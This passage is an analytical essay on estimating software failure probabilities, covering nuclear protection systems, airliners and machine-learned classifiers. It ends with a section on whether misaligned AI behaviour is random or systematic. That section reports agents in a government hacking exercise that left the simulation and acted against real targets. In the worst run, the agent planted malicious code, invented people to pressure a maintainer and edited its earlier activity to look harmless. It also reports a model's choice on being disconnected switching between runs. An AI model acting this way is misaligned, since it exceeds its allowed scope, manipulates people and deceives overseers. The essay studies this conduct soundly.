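US regulators have treated these numbers as supporting evidence. At the 2014 meeting, NRC staff told the advisory committee that quantitative reliability analysis could provide insights but was not enough for a finding of "reasonable assurance", which they need to issue a licence. They agreed with committee members that a probability could not replace design principles such as redundancy, independence and simplicity. In 2017, when NRC published the testing study, it still described its licensing of digital systems as based on deterministic engineering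 criteria.

In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy on common-cause failure in digital systems so that applicants could use risk-informed arguments about how much protection they need against such failures. Under such a policy, the assumed probability that all channels fail together can affect whether a plant has to install a separate backup.

British practice depends more directly on a probability of software failure. Operators must justify a nuclear plant's safety with a probabilistic assessment, and a computer-based protection system needs a pfd that covers both software and hardware failures. Regulators also set the lowest pfd that anyone may claim for such a system.

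## How much evidence a small probability needs

Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accepted that a program in service fails at random because its inputs arrive at random. But they concluded that nobody could measure the failure rate of software that flies aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini, who have always defended probabilities for software, reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Daniels and Tudor, who attack such probabilities, cite both papers. The two camps therefore come closest on the practical question of how anyone could know that a program's failure probability is small, if it has one.

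### Counting demands without a failure

Suppose a program has a pfd of p, and testers give it n independent demands from its operational profile. It passes one demand with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The testers want confidence C that the pfd is below p. They therefore choose n so that a program as bad as p would have a chance of only 1 − C of passing every test:

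```
e^(−np) = 1 − C
n = ln(1 / (1 − C)) / p

C = 95%:   n = 3.0 / p
C = 99%:   n = 4.6 / p
```

To support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the program must pass 30,000 demands in a row. The shutdown program at plant A has exactly that pfd because of its mistyped limit, so it would have one chance in 20 of passing them all.

Strictly, the 95% describes the test, which would catch a program that bad 19 times in 20. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, reads it as a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. That reading requires an assumption about which pfds were likely before the tests. If every value was equally likely, the two readings give almost the same number. Chu and colleagues assumed equal likelihood for the reactor loop, and the top of their range, 300 failures per million demands, is 3 divided by their 10,000 tests.

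The table in Annex D of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, follows the same rule, with p set to the stricter edge of each SIL band. SIL 3 covers pfds from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, so the table requires 30,000 demands, which is 3 divided by 1/10,000. Ladkin uses the looser edge, so his counts are a tenth as large.

| SIL | Demands, Annex D: 95% | Demands, Annex D: 99% | Demands, Ladkin: 95% | Hours, Annex D: 95% | Hours, Annex D: 99% | Hours, Ladkin: 95% |
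|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3,000 | 300 million | 460 million | 30 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 300 | 30 million | 46 million | 3 million |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 30 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300,000 |

One entry in the table differs from Daniels and Tudor's copy, which gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. Their copy gives 3 million hours for 95%, and higher confidence requires more evidence. The formula and the other rows both imply 4.6 million, so 460,000 looks like a misprint.

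A function qualifies for SIL 3 if its pfd is below 1 in 1,000, so evidence for that limit is enough to support the literal claim. But software that only just meets the limit leaves no allowance for failures of the sensors and valves. Annex D's counts are based on a tenth of that limit for the software, or 1 in 10,000.

The choice of count can decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Ladkin describes a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours behind it, which is more than enough by Ladkin's count but too little by Annex D's. Ladkin thinks neither count applies, because an operating system accumulates data from start-up to shutdown. The natural trial is therefore one whole session, including everything the system received during it, and practically no session ever repeats. Annex D nevertheless calls its approach "particularly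 appropriate" for operating systems.

A protection system needs a large but manageable number of test demands. If a simulated demand takes a minute, 30,000 demands take three weeks and 300,000 take seven months.

### One failure in a billion hours

For flight controls, which work continuously, the same calculation gives impractically long test times. A program that fails once in a billion hours will run for an average of about 114,000 years before its first failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long without any failure, or about 342,000 years on one unit.

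Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years when testing one unit, 114,155 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

An airline fleet provides a much bigger test, but still too few flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years. This implies that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in total. If it flew all of them without a failure, the rule would support a rate of 3 failures in 100 million hours, which is 30 times worse than the target, and even the last aircraft would by then be due for scrapping.

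Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to their ten-hour target would take if each input needed a tenth of a second to test. It would take 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so their tests would run no faster than real time. They also warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually need more computing for each one, and that someone has to check every answer.

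Littlewood and Strigini put the difficulty in a form that is easier to remember. They imagine an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives each rate λ a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over those weights gives:

```
P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)
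```

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand, and about one chance in 1,000 of another million. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody starts from such beliefs, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied with a short test. In one of their examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has been tested for a thousand hours without a failure. To be satisfied, the observer must have given the program a 46% chance of surviving the million hours before the test began. The test raised that to 50%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the observer's earlier confidence was justified.

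### What a repair does to the evidence

The test counts assume that the program passes every test and that nobody changes it. If the program fails once and the testers leave it unchanged, 47,400 demands support the same 95% claim as 30,000 without a failure. But nobody would knowingly leave a dangerous fault in a protection system, and once the programmers repair it, the test results come from a program that is no longer in use.

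Daniels and Tudor say that the count must start again after any change, unless someone can show that the earlier data still apply. The new count is valid only for that version on the hardware that ran it. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry also treats any changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch.

Most repairs are improvements, but a careless one can introduce a new fault much worse than the old one, and only a long run without failures will show that it has not. Littlewood and Strigini note that the developers of some large systems eventually reached a stage at which another repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to raise it.

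Reliability growth models use the history of repairs to estimate a program's current failure rate, by fitting a curve to the rate as it falls. Littlewood and Strigini trust the better models for modest reliability targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In their example of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

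Butler and Finelli extended such curves to their ten-hour target for six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the curves remained accurate down to that target, finding just the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

### Starting from a partly stated belief

If a short test can support a strong claim only when combined with strong prior belief, engineers need a disciplined way to state that belief. Few could say how probable they think every possible pfd is, and conservative Bayesian inference does not require this. The engineer states only what she is prepared to defend, and the analyst fills in the rest in the way that is worst for the claim. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind that combines operating history with evidence that a program is free of faults.

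Suppose she is 95% sure that the program has no fault that could make it fail on a demand. She has no view on how often it would fail if she were wrong. Call her doubt q, and let f be the pfd of the faulty program. The chance that a faulty program passes n demands and then fails on the next is (1 − f)ⁿ × f. If f is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and if f is tiny, it hardly matters. The worst value lies in between, at about 1/n, where the product is about 1/(e × n), with e = 2.718. This leads to an upper limit:

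```
P(failure on next demand) ≤ q / (1 − q) × 1 / (e × n)

q = 5%, n = 10,000:   about 2 in a million
```

Chu and colleagues, who assumed no prior knowledge, got 100 in a million from the same number of tests without a failure. The engineer's single statement makes the estimate fifty times smaller. Even if she thought there was a 50% chance of a fault, the limit would be under 40 in a million.

That is a big return on one number, so everything depends on whether the number is sound. One possible source is the developers' past work. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. An observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next project at

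```
(n + 1) / (n + 2)
```

To reach 95% this way, the developers need 18 earlier programs, all comparable with the new one and all faultless. Even establishing that the 18 were faultless is hard, because a program that has never failed may contain a fault that no input has triggered yet.

A formal proof could justify a smaller doubt, but people and tools make mistakes in proofs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) regretted that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. An engineer could use such figures to defend her 5%. Otherwise it is an expert's opinion, and the formula's result only looks like a measurement.

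### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same reasoning justifies partial credit for an earlier version's record, which a strict restart would discard. Suppose the shutdown program has passed 30,000 demands, so its estimated pfd by Chu's method is about 33 in a million. The programmers then change how it stores its maintenance log. After studying the change, the engineers are 99% sure that it can't affect the program's response to any demand.

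If nobody tests the new version, the remaining 1% could hide a fault that makes the program fail every time, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100. If the new version passes m demands, the extra term shrinks:

```
new pfd ≤ old pfd + about q / (e × m)

q = 1%, m = 3,000:   33 in a million + about 1 in a million
```

So 3,000 tests preserve most of the value of the earlier 30,000. This depends on the engineers' 1% figure and on the new version having the same operational profile as the old one.

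Machine designers have long relied on something similar. They change a few weak parts, leave the new model in service until it has its own service record, and then change a few more. Littlewood and Strigini think this is good practice for software too, but they doubt that it can deliver extreme reliability. Even in a steel structure, strengthening one part can shift the load onto another part not designed to carry it. Programs are more complex, so an engineer can be 99% sure about a change only if the parts interact in a few simple ways.

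### One program that may be perfect

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that nobody can simply multiply two different programs' probabilities of failure on demand, and Butler and Finelli showed why testing can't justify the multiplication either. They considered three programs that vote on each answer. Each program runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the three fail independently, the voted system gives a wrong answer about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in any one hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Narrowing that range requires measuring how often the programs fail together, which again means estimating a very small probability from tests. Programs that fail together once in ten million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint failure.

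Littlewood and Rushby's argument from "possible perfection" avoids that measurement. In the earlier example, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for the complex program and a 5% chance of any fault in the simple one gave a limit of 1 in 20,000 for the pair. If 3,000 clean demands supported the first figure, reaching this limit would take far fewer tests than measuring the pair directly. Daniels and Tudor, who want more formal proof and fewer statistics, cite the idea with approval because it lets people who prove things about programs contribute to a probability.

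The argument is weaker if both programs may contain the same mistake. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the specification gave both teams the wrong start-up limit, 33 bar instead of 30. At plant B, both programs would then fail together on 1 demand in 200. This adds 1% of 1 in 200, or 1 in 20,000, and doubles the total. More testing against the same specification would not reduce this added probability.

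### The British limit

British nuclear regulators have dealt with doubts like these by limiting the reliability that anyone may claim for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance drafted in 1991 said that a safety assessment must never assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Later guidance kept that limit for computer-based safety systems, but allowed for a lower one if software engineering advances enough to support a strong case. The 2023 edition of *Computer Based Safety Systems*, published by the current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), made no technical changes to the previous edition, and the next major review is due in December 2026, so the limit has probably not changed.

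A fixed limit makes sense if testing can't reduce the main doubts. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that this shifted the doubt to the equipment that runs the tests and the method for judging the answers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judging method accepts a kind of wrong answer that the program gives on 1 demand in 100. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd), however many tests the program has passed.

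The limit also means that designers must get the rest of the required safety from outside the computer-based system. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. If designers can claim no better than 1 in 10,000 for the computer-based part, other equipment, such as a hard-wired system, must supply the remaining factor of 1,000 and fail independently of the computers. For the UK EPR, a reactor proposed later for Britain, the requirement was 1 in a billion, so the remaining factor rises to 100,000.

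Other writers have credited Littlewood and Strigini with showing that no one can ever justify a pfd below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini deny having said so, and they call the idea of a single limit for all systems "absurd". A nuclear protection system might in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system beneath it, whereas air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. The two would let the limit depend on the evidence engineers can collect about each system. That is more rational than setting a single figure, though it gives applicants much more room to argue.

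### Airliners

Testing can therefore support a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 for a protection system, as Sizewell B's software showed. Critics of such a claim have to dispute its conditions, such as the realism of the test demands, because the amount of evidence is adequate.

The one-in-a-billion failure probability required of airliners is too small to measure. Butler and Finelli saw two alternatives, relaxing the requirement or no longer measuring whether a system meets it, and found neither appealing. Aviation chose the second. The committee behind its software standard looked for methods of estimating the probability of remaining errors but found none that deserved enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement for software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation still requires a very low failure probability but certifies software by a method that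 can't show the requirement is met.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating careful development as evidence that a program is perfect, since reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault. These methods reveal little about how often an imperfect program would fail. For an airliner, evidence of perfection might be more useful. A rate of one failure in a billion hours gives a 1 in 10 chance of at least one failure in the fleet's lifetime. A regulator who was 90% sure that the software had no dangerous fault could offer the public the same odds without knowing a failure rate. The risk would be different, though, because if the software did have such a fault, every aircraft would carry it, and several might crash before anyone found it.

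## Machine-learned components, which are fixed programs with measured error rates

Developers of a neural network that recognizes signs in camera images expect it to get some images wrong. They routinely measure what fraction it gets wrong and publish the figure as its error rate. The developers of an airliner's flight controls, by contrast, can hope that their software has no dangerous fault.

Yet these errors are systematic by IEC 61508's definition. In machine learning, developers give a program a large set of labelled images, and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. If the developers then freeze the weights, the network is a fixed function, and every copy will misread the same image in the same way every time until someone changes the weights. When Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally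 stochastic", the phrase fits the training, which depends on the examples the developers happened to collect, better than the finished network.

Delseny and colleagues also list three reasons errors remain. The type of function the developers chose may be unable to match the right answers exactly, the training images are only a sample, and the search for good weights may stop before it reaches the best ones.

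### An alert for taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out how low a network's error rate must be for an aircraft system to meet its safety target. The system is an emergency braking system for taxiing. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a network looks for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. (It can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.)

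Pilots are supposed to see the signs anyway, so a faulty alert counts as a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment assigned part of this allowance, 4 failures in 10,000 flights, to signs that the learned component misses. Pai halves that figure, mainly because an average flight encounters two such signs, so the target is fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

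The network judges 12 images on each approach to a sign. A simple program then counts the detections and confirms the sign if there are at least six, in any order, so the component fails when the network misses seven or more. If every image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

```
P(no confirmation) = sum of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

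C(12, k) = the number of ways to pick which k of the 12 images are misses

p = 10%:     0.5 in 10,000
p = 12.4%:   2 in 10,000 (the target)
```

Pai requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images, which leaves some margin. With a network that misses one image in ten, the component fails once in 20,000 approaches. The earlier assessment used a cruder formula and allowed a miss rate of 19% with five detections. By the binomial formula, that combination would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice Pai's target.

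In the fault tree, this neural network failure has its own box with a probability, alongside the random hardware failures. But following aviation's recommended practice, Pai leaves out logic errors in the hand-written software that acts on the network's output in the braking controller and the flight warning system.

Pai acknowledges that this is unconventional and justifies it much as Littlewood and Ladkin would, by adding up the probabilities of the images that the network gets wrong. Pai also proves that for a yes-or-no classifier, this total equals the long-run error rate on new images. Machine learning developers already try to estimate this rate, which is called the generalization error.

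### Misses that come together

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as independent trials, but the system has only about 1.2 seconds to take them. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The time is short because the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the system must detect a sign within 85 metres, a distance that must also allow for the pilot's three-second reaction time and for braking.

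The table gives the results when a miss on one image makes a miss on the next more likely, assuming that each outcome depends only on the one before. The network misses 10% of all images in every row, so measuring its error rate would not distinguish the rows.

| Chance of a miss right after a miss | Chance of a miss right after a hit | Component fails to confirm the sign | Compared with the target |
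|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | a quarter |
| 28% | 8% | 1 in 730 | 7 times |
| 55% | 5% | 1 in 66 | 76 times |
| 82% | 2% | 1 in 16 | 310 times |
| 100% | 0% | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

A few difficult signs could push the component over its target failure rate. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000 the sign is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, while on the other approaches it misses just under 10% at random. The component then fails about five times as often as the target allows, although the error rate per image is still 10%. This example follows Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, with images in place of the programs.

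Pai concedes that successive images are not independent but argues that this does no harm, because the binomial formula is used only to set the requirements. To check that a real component meets them, developers must use realistic, correlated sequences of images rather than the formula. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between that of a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on it represent "the tolerable worst-case".

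The table contradicts this last argument for the miss rate, since a network can meet the 10% limit and still fail 500 times as often as the original target allows. Pai's method still works because its requirements also include that target, fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. But testers would have to check the target directly, which takes 15,000 independent approaches without a failure for 95% confidence (3 ÷ 0.0002).

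Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A team could take that many images on 2,200 approaches, but the 12 images from each approach would not be independent.

### Why a failure probability may suit a learned component

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, thought that learned components could have better safety cases than ordinary software. They saw no practical way to find the failure probability of an ordinary program with no operating history. For a classifier, however, developers can measure the error rate in experiments and use learning theory to calculate an upper limit on the true rate. Safety engineers could then use that limit in the hazard analysis.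 Kaindl and Kramer presented this as a vision, and admitted that the limits available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues accepted that a learned component fails systematically. They still argued for setting it a probabilistic target, because some faults are very likely to remain and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

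In principle, both reasons also apply to ordinary software, since Chu and colleagues tested a reactor's control software in much the same way. But classifiers fail far more often than the software safety engineers are used to, which is partly why their error rates are easy to measure. A few hundred images are enough to reveal a miss rate of 10%, whereas Chu's team counted no software failures in 10,000 tests.

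Checking a program against its specification, the alternative to giving it a number, also works less well for a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts unchanged, explains that in machine learning the training data take the place of a specification. Nobody can then trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Developers who add training images to reduce one risk may also disturb what the network had learned about another. In a conventional program, a programmer who finds a wrong pressure limit can usually correct it without changing the rest.

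### The rate holds only for the inputs sampled

Kläs and colleagues show how quickly a measured rate loses its value when conditions change. In their example, a car has to recognize stop signs on public roads in Germany. The component fails if it misses a sign without warning that it might be wrong, and it may do so on no more than 2 images in 1,000. Its developers test it on 100,000 representative German images of stop signs. To claim with 99.99% confidence that it meets the target, they must find fewer than 149 misses. (A network exactly at the limit would average 200.)

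The car may also leave the conditions the component was intended for, for example if it crosses into France or Germany redesigns its signs. No sample can represent everything outside those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 5 images in 10,000 come from outside, they account for a quarter of the allowed failures. The limit for German roads then drops to 1.5 in 1,000, and the developers can accept only about 105 misses in their test. If 20 images in 10,000 came from outside, even a network that made no mistakes in Germany would only just meet the target.

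The figure of 5 in 10,000 has to come from records of where cars have driven and from experts' estimates, and it rises over time as signs and streets change. The component's failure probability is therefore partly a degree of belief, no matter how many images the developers have tested.

Kaindl and Kramer suggested treating this problem like the effect of temperature on hardware. Engineers can state separate hardware failure rates for hot and cold conditions, and a driving system could similarly have one rate for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city. They also borrowed chemical risk assessment's concept of an "applicability domain", the range of inputs on which a classifier is reliable. The classifier should return no answer outside that range, but this helps only if the system can detect when it has left the range.

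Ordinary software has the same difficulty, as when the shutdown program's pfd differed between plants A and B. But an engineer can read that program, find the wrong limit and work out which pressures are dangerous. Nobody can list the inputs on which a large image network fails. TR 5469 describes how image changes too small for people to notice can completely alter a network's answer. An attacker can search for such changes, and an error rate measured on ordinary images does not indicate how often the attacker will succeed.

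### How the standards classify these errors

TR 5469 repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure word for word. It adds that AI models are often deterministic even though their outputs seem probabilistic, and it creates no new category of failure for them. Instead, it sorts the technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it using existing safety standards.
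- Class II: existing standards cover part of the work, and additional methods can cover the rest.
- Class III: nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

For the part that existing standards do not cover, TR 5469 recommends evidence about the process and the results. Developers should be able to show, for example, that their training and test data cover every hazard they identified. Where they cannot prove that a function is safe, they can derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system, then choose the number of tests to match. TR 5469 warns that such tests give only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval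 depends on the test data being similar enough to the data in use.

It also suggests including rare but dangerous events more often than they really occur, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find faults, but developers would have to reweight the results before using the error rate to estimate how often the component will fail.

TR 5469 is only advisory, as the certification company Nemko points out. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will start with requirements, followed by guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

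The car industry has moved further from the old division. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. UL Solutions, another certification company, divides these insufficiencies into performance limitations and gaps in the specification. A network that misses a faded sign fits the description of a performance limitation, because no part has broken and its developers may have made no identifiable mistake.

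ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, combines the two approaches. It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as three separate sources of risk (ISO, 2024). BSI, the British standards body, follows this division in a worked example about a traffic sign detector. BSI analyses errors caused by the network's insufficiencies and assumes that engineers deal elsewhere with hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer running the network.

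The extra category lets engineers discuss an acceptable rate of missed signs without seeming to tolerate design mistakes. The misses still meet IEC 61508's definition of systematic failure, though, because retraining a network changes its design.

The documents differ in whether they ask for a number, evidence about the process, or both:

| Document | Number for a learned component | Evidence about the development process |
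|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Part 3 (2010) | not required | required |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | suggested, derived from the system's target | suggested |
| ISO 21448 | validation targets, which developers set for the function | required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | considers quantitative targets together with qualitative arguments | required |
| Civil aviation, as Pai expects it to develop | required | required |

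Kläs and colleagues had already proposed that developers argue both that the failure probability is below its target and, separately, that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second argument matters when the target is lenient. For example, a driver may be better off with a warning system that often misses hazards than with none, but the system's makers should still correct the faults they can.

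Aviation's rules for machine-learned components are unfinished. Pai expects regulators to require a failure probability as well as the usual development assurance. In 2024, Europe's aviation regulator proposed linking safety targets to measures of a model's performance. The industry committees writing the detailed guidance had not published it when Pai's paper appeared.

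## Whether misaligned AI behaviour is random or systematic

Misaligned behaviour occurs when an AI system that is able to do its task acts on aims or in ways its developers did not intend. It differs from a lack of ability, such as a sign detector's failure to read a faded sign. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through many steps on its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs left the exercise and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet.

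The failures occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. By IEC 61508's definition they were systematic, because nothing in the agents had worn out and copies of a model share any flaw in its weights. As with the shutdown program, they can still have a frequency, but its meaning depends heavily on what is being counted.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A language model writes its answer in small pieces. For each piece it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software that runs the model usually picks one at random in those proportions. The same prompt can therefore lead to different behaviour on different runs. In Ladkin's urn, such a prompt has balls of both colours, and the formula for the pfd needs one more term:

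```
rate = sum of Q(i) × r(i) over every prompt i

Q(i) = the probability that prompt i arrives
r(i) = the share of runs on prompt i in which the model misbehaves
```

For the shutdown program, r(i) was always 0 or 1. For a language model it can be anything in between. Even someone who knew every Q(i) and r(i) for one model would not know them for the next, and in practice nobody knows them all for any model. That makes four sources of uncertainty:

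| What is uncertain | Example | Kind of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the software draws | The same prompt leads to an attack on one run in five | Frequency, which testers can measure by repeating the prompt |
| Which prompts arrive | One user in 1,000 sets an impossible task | Frequency, as long as usage stays stable |
| Which model a training run produces | Training again from a different random start might have given a harmless model | Frequency over many training runs, but usually a degree of belief in practice |
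| What a finished model would do on untried prompts | The model might resist a shutdown that nobody has yet attempted | Degree of belief |

The share of training runs that would produce a misaligned AI resembles the share of programming teams that would make a given mistake in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Developers could measure the first share by training many AIs in the same way, but they rarely train the same large AI twice. After training, an AI's weights are fixed, and the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing what those weights will do.

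All four can lead to the same probability, as the two engineers' estimates for the shutdown program did. A 1% chance of misbehaviour on the next run may mean that the model misbehaves at random in one run out of 100, or that one prompt in 100 always triggers misbehaviour. Either would produce about ten incidents in 1,000 runs. The 1% may also mean that an engineer is 99% sure the model is harmless, but expects it to misbehave on every run if it isn't. In that case, 1,000 runs would produce either no incidents or 1,000.

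### How much of a model's error is inconsistent

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' errors vary from run to run. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Many researchers worry about a very capable system that steadily pursues the wrong goal, but Hägele and colleagues asked whether models instead tend to fail like a "hot mess", in ways that serve no consistent goal.

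They used a standard division from statistics:

```
error       = bias² + variance
incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if variance accounts for nearly all of the error. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and repeated the questions, so their results cover variation from sampling and small prompt changes, but not differences between training runs.

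Their programming tasks give the simplest example. Suppose that a model's code passes a certain test in 24 of 30 runs, so it fails with a frequency e of 20%. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives:

```
error       = e            = 0.20
bias²       = e²           = 0.04
variance    = e × (1 − e)  = 0.16
incoherence = 1 − e        = 80%
```

For one pass-or-fail test, then, incoherence is the pass rate. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a failed run would pass if repeated. (The mean of e² is the chance that two runs of the same test both fail, just as Eckhardt and Lee's mean of θ² was the chance that two programs both fail.) A failure that is rare on every task therefore counts as almost entirely incoherent, whatever the model does when it fails.

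Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and the openly available Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), attempted 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities. The shortcut above does not apply exactly to this version, but other versions gave similar patterns.

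Their most robust finding is that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Since models reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split the 30 answers at the median length, and the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. One question asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and its choice switched between A and B on almost every attempt. (They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.)

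Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They also report an earlier survey of 15 people, some of whom ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, while others ranked the same list by coherence. Entries ranked higher for intelligence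 tended to rank lower for coherence.

They predict from this that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They note that bias can only be measured against a right answer, which open-ended goals and hidden objectives do not provide. They did not investigate why longer reasoning leads to more variance, and they believe that none of their tasks had a badly chosen training objective. They expect bias to dominate the errors of a capable model trained on a wrong objective, so they recommend more research on that problem.

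### The critics and the replies

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" suggests far more than the study measured. Incoherence is a ratio, so a model can have tiny errors of both kinds and still score close to 1. One commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent. RobertM also thought the results on model size were mixed at best and supported no conclusion about superintelligent systems.

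In a reply, the authors' side conceded that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished this from consistency within one run, which the study had not measured. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior authors, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He would much rather have a model whose errors are mostly variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would then differ between copies and over time.

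AISI's incident is a reason to doubt that reassurance. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions. If all 43 are treated as repeats of one task, the formula gives an incoherence of 79%, because the behaviour varied between runs. Yet within the most serious run, the agent persistently pursued a single aim. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

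*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, questions the finding about length. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify almost any. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model wrote them. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out.

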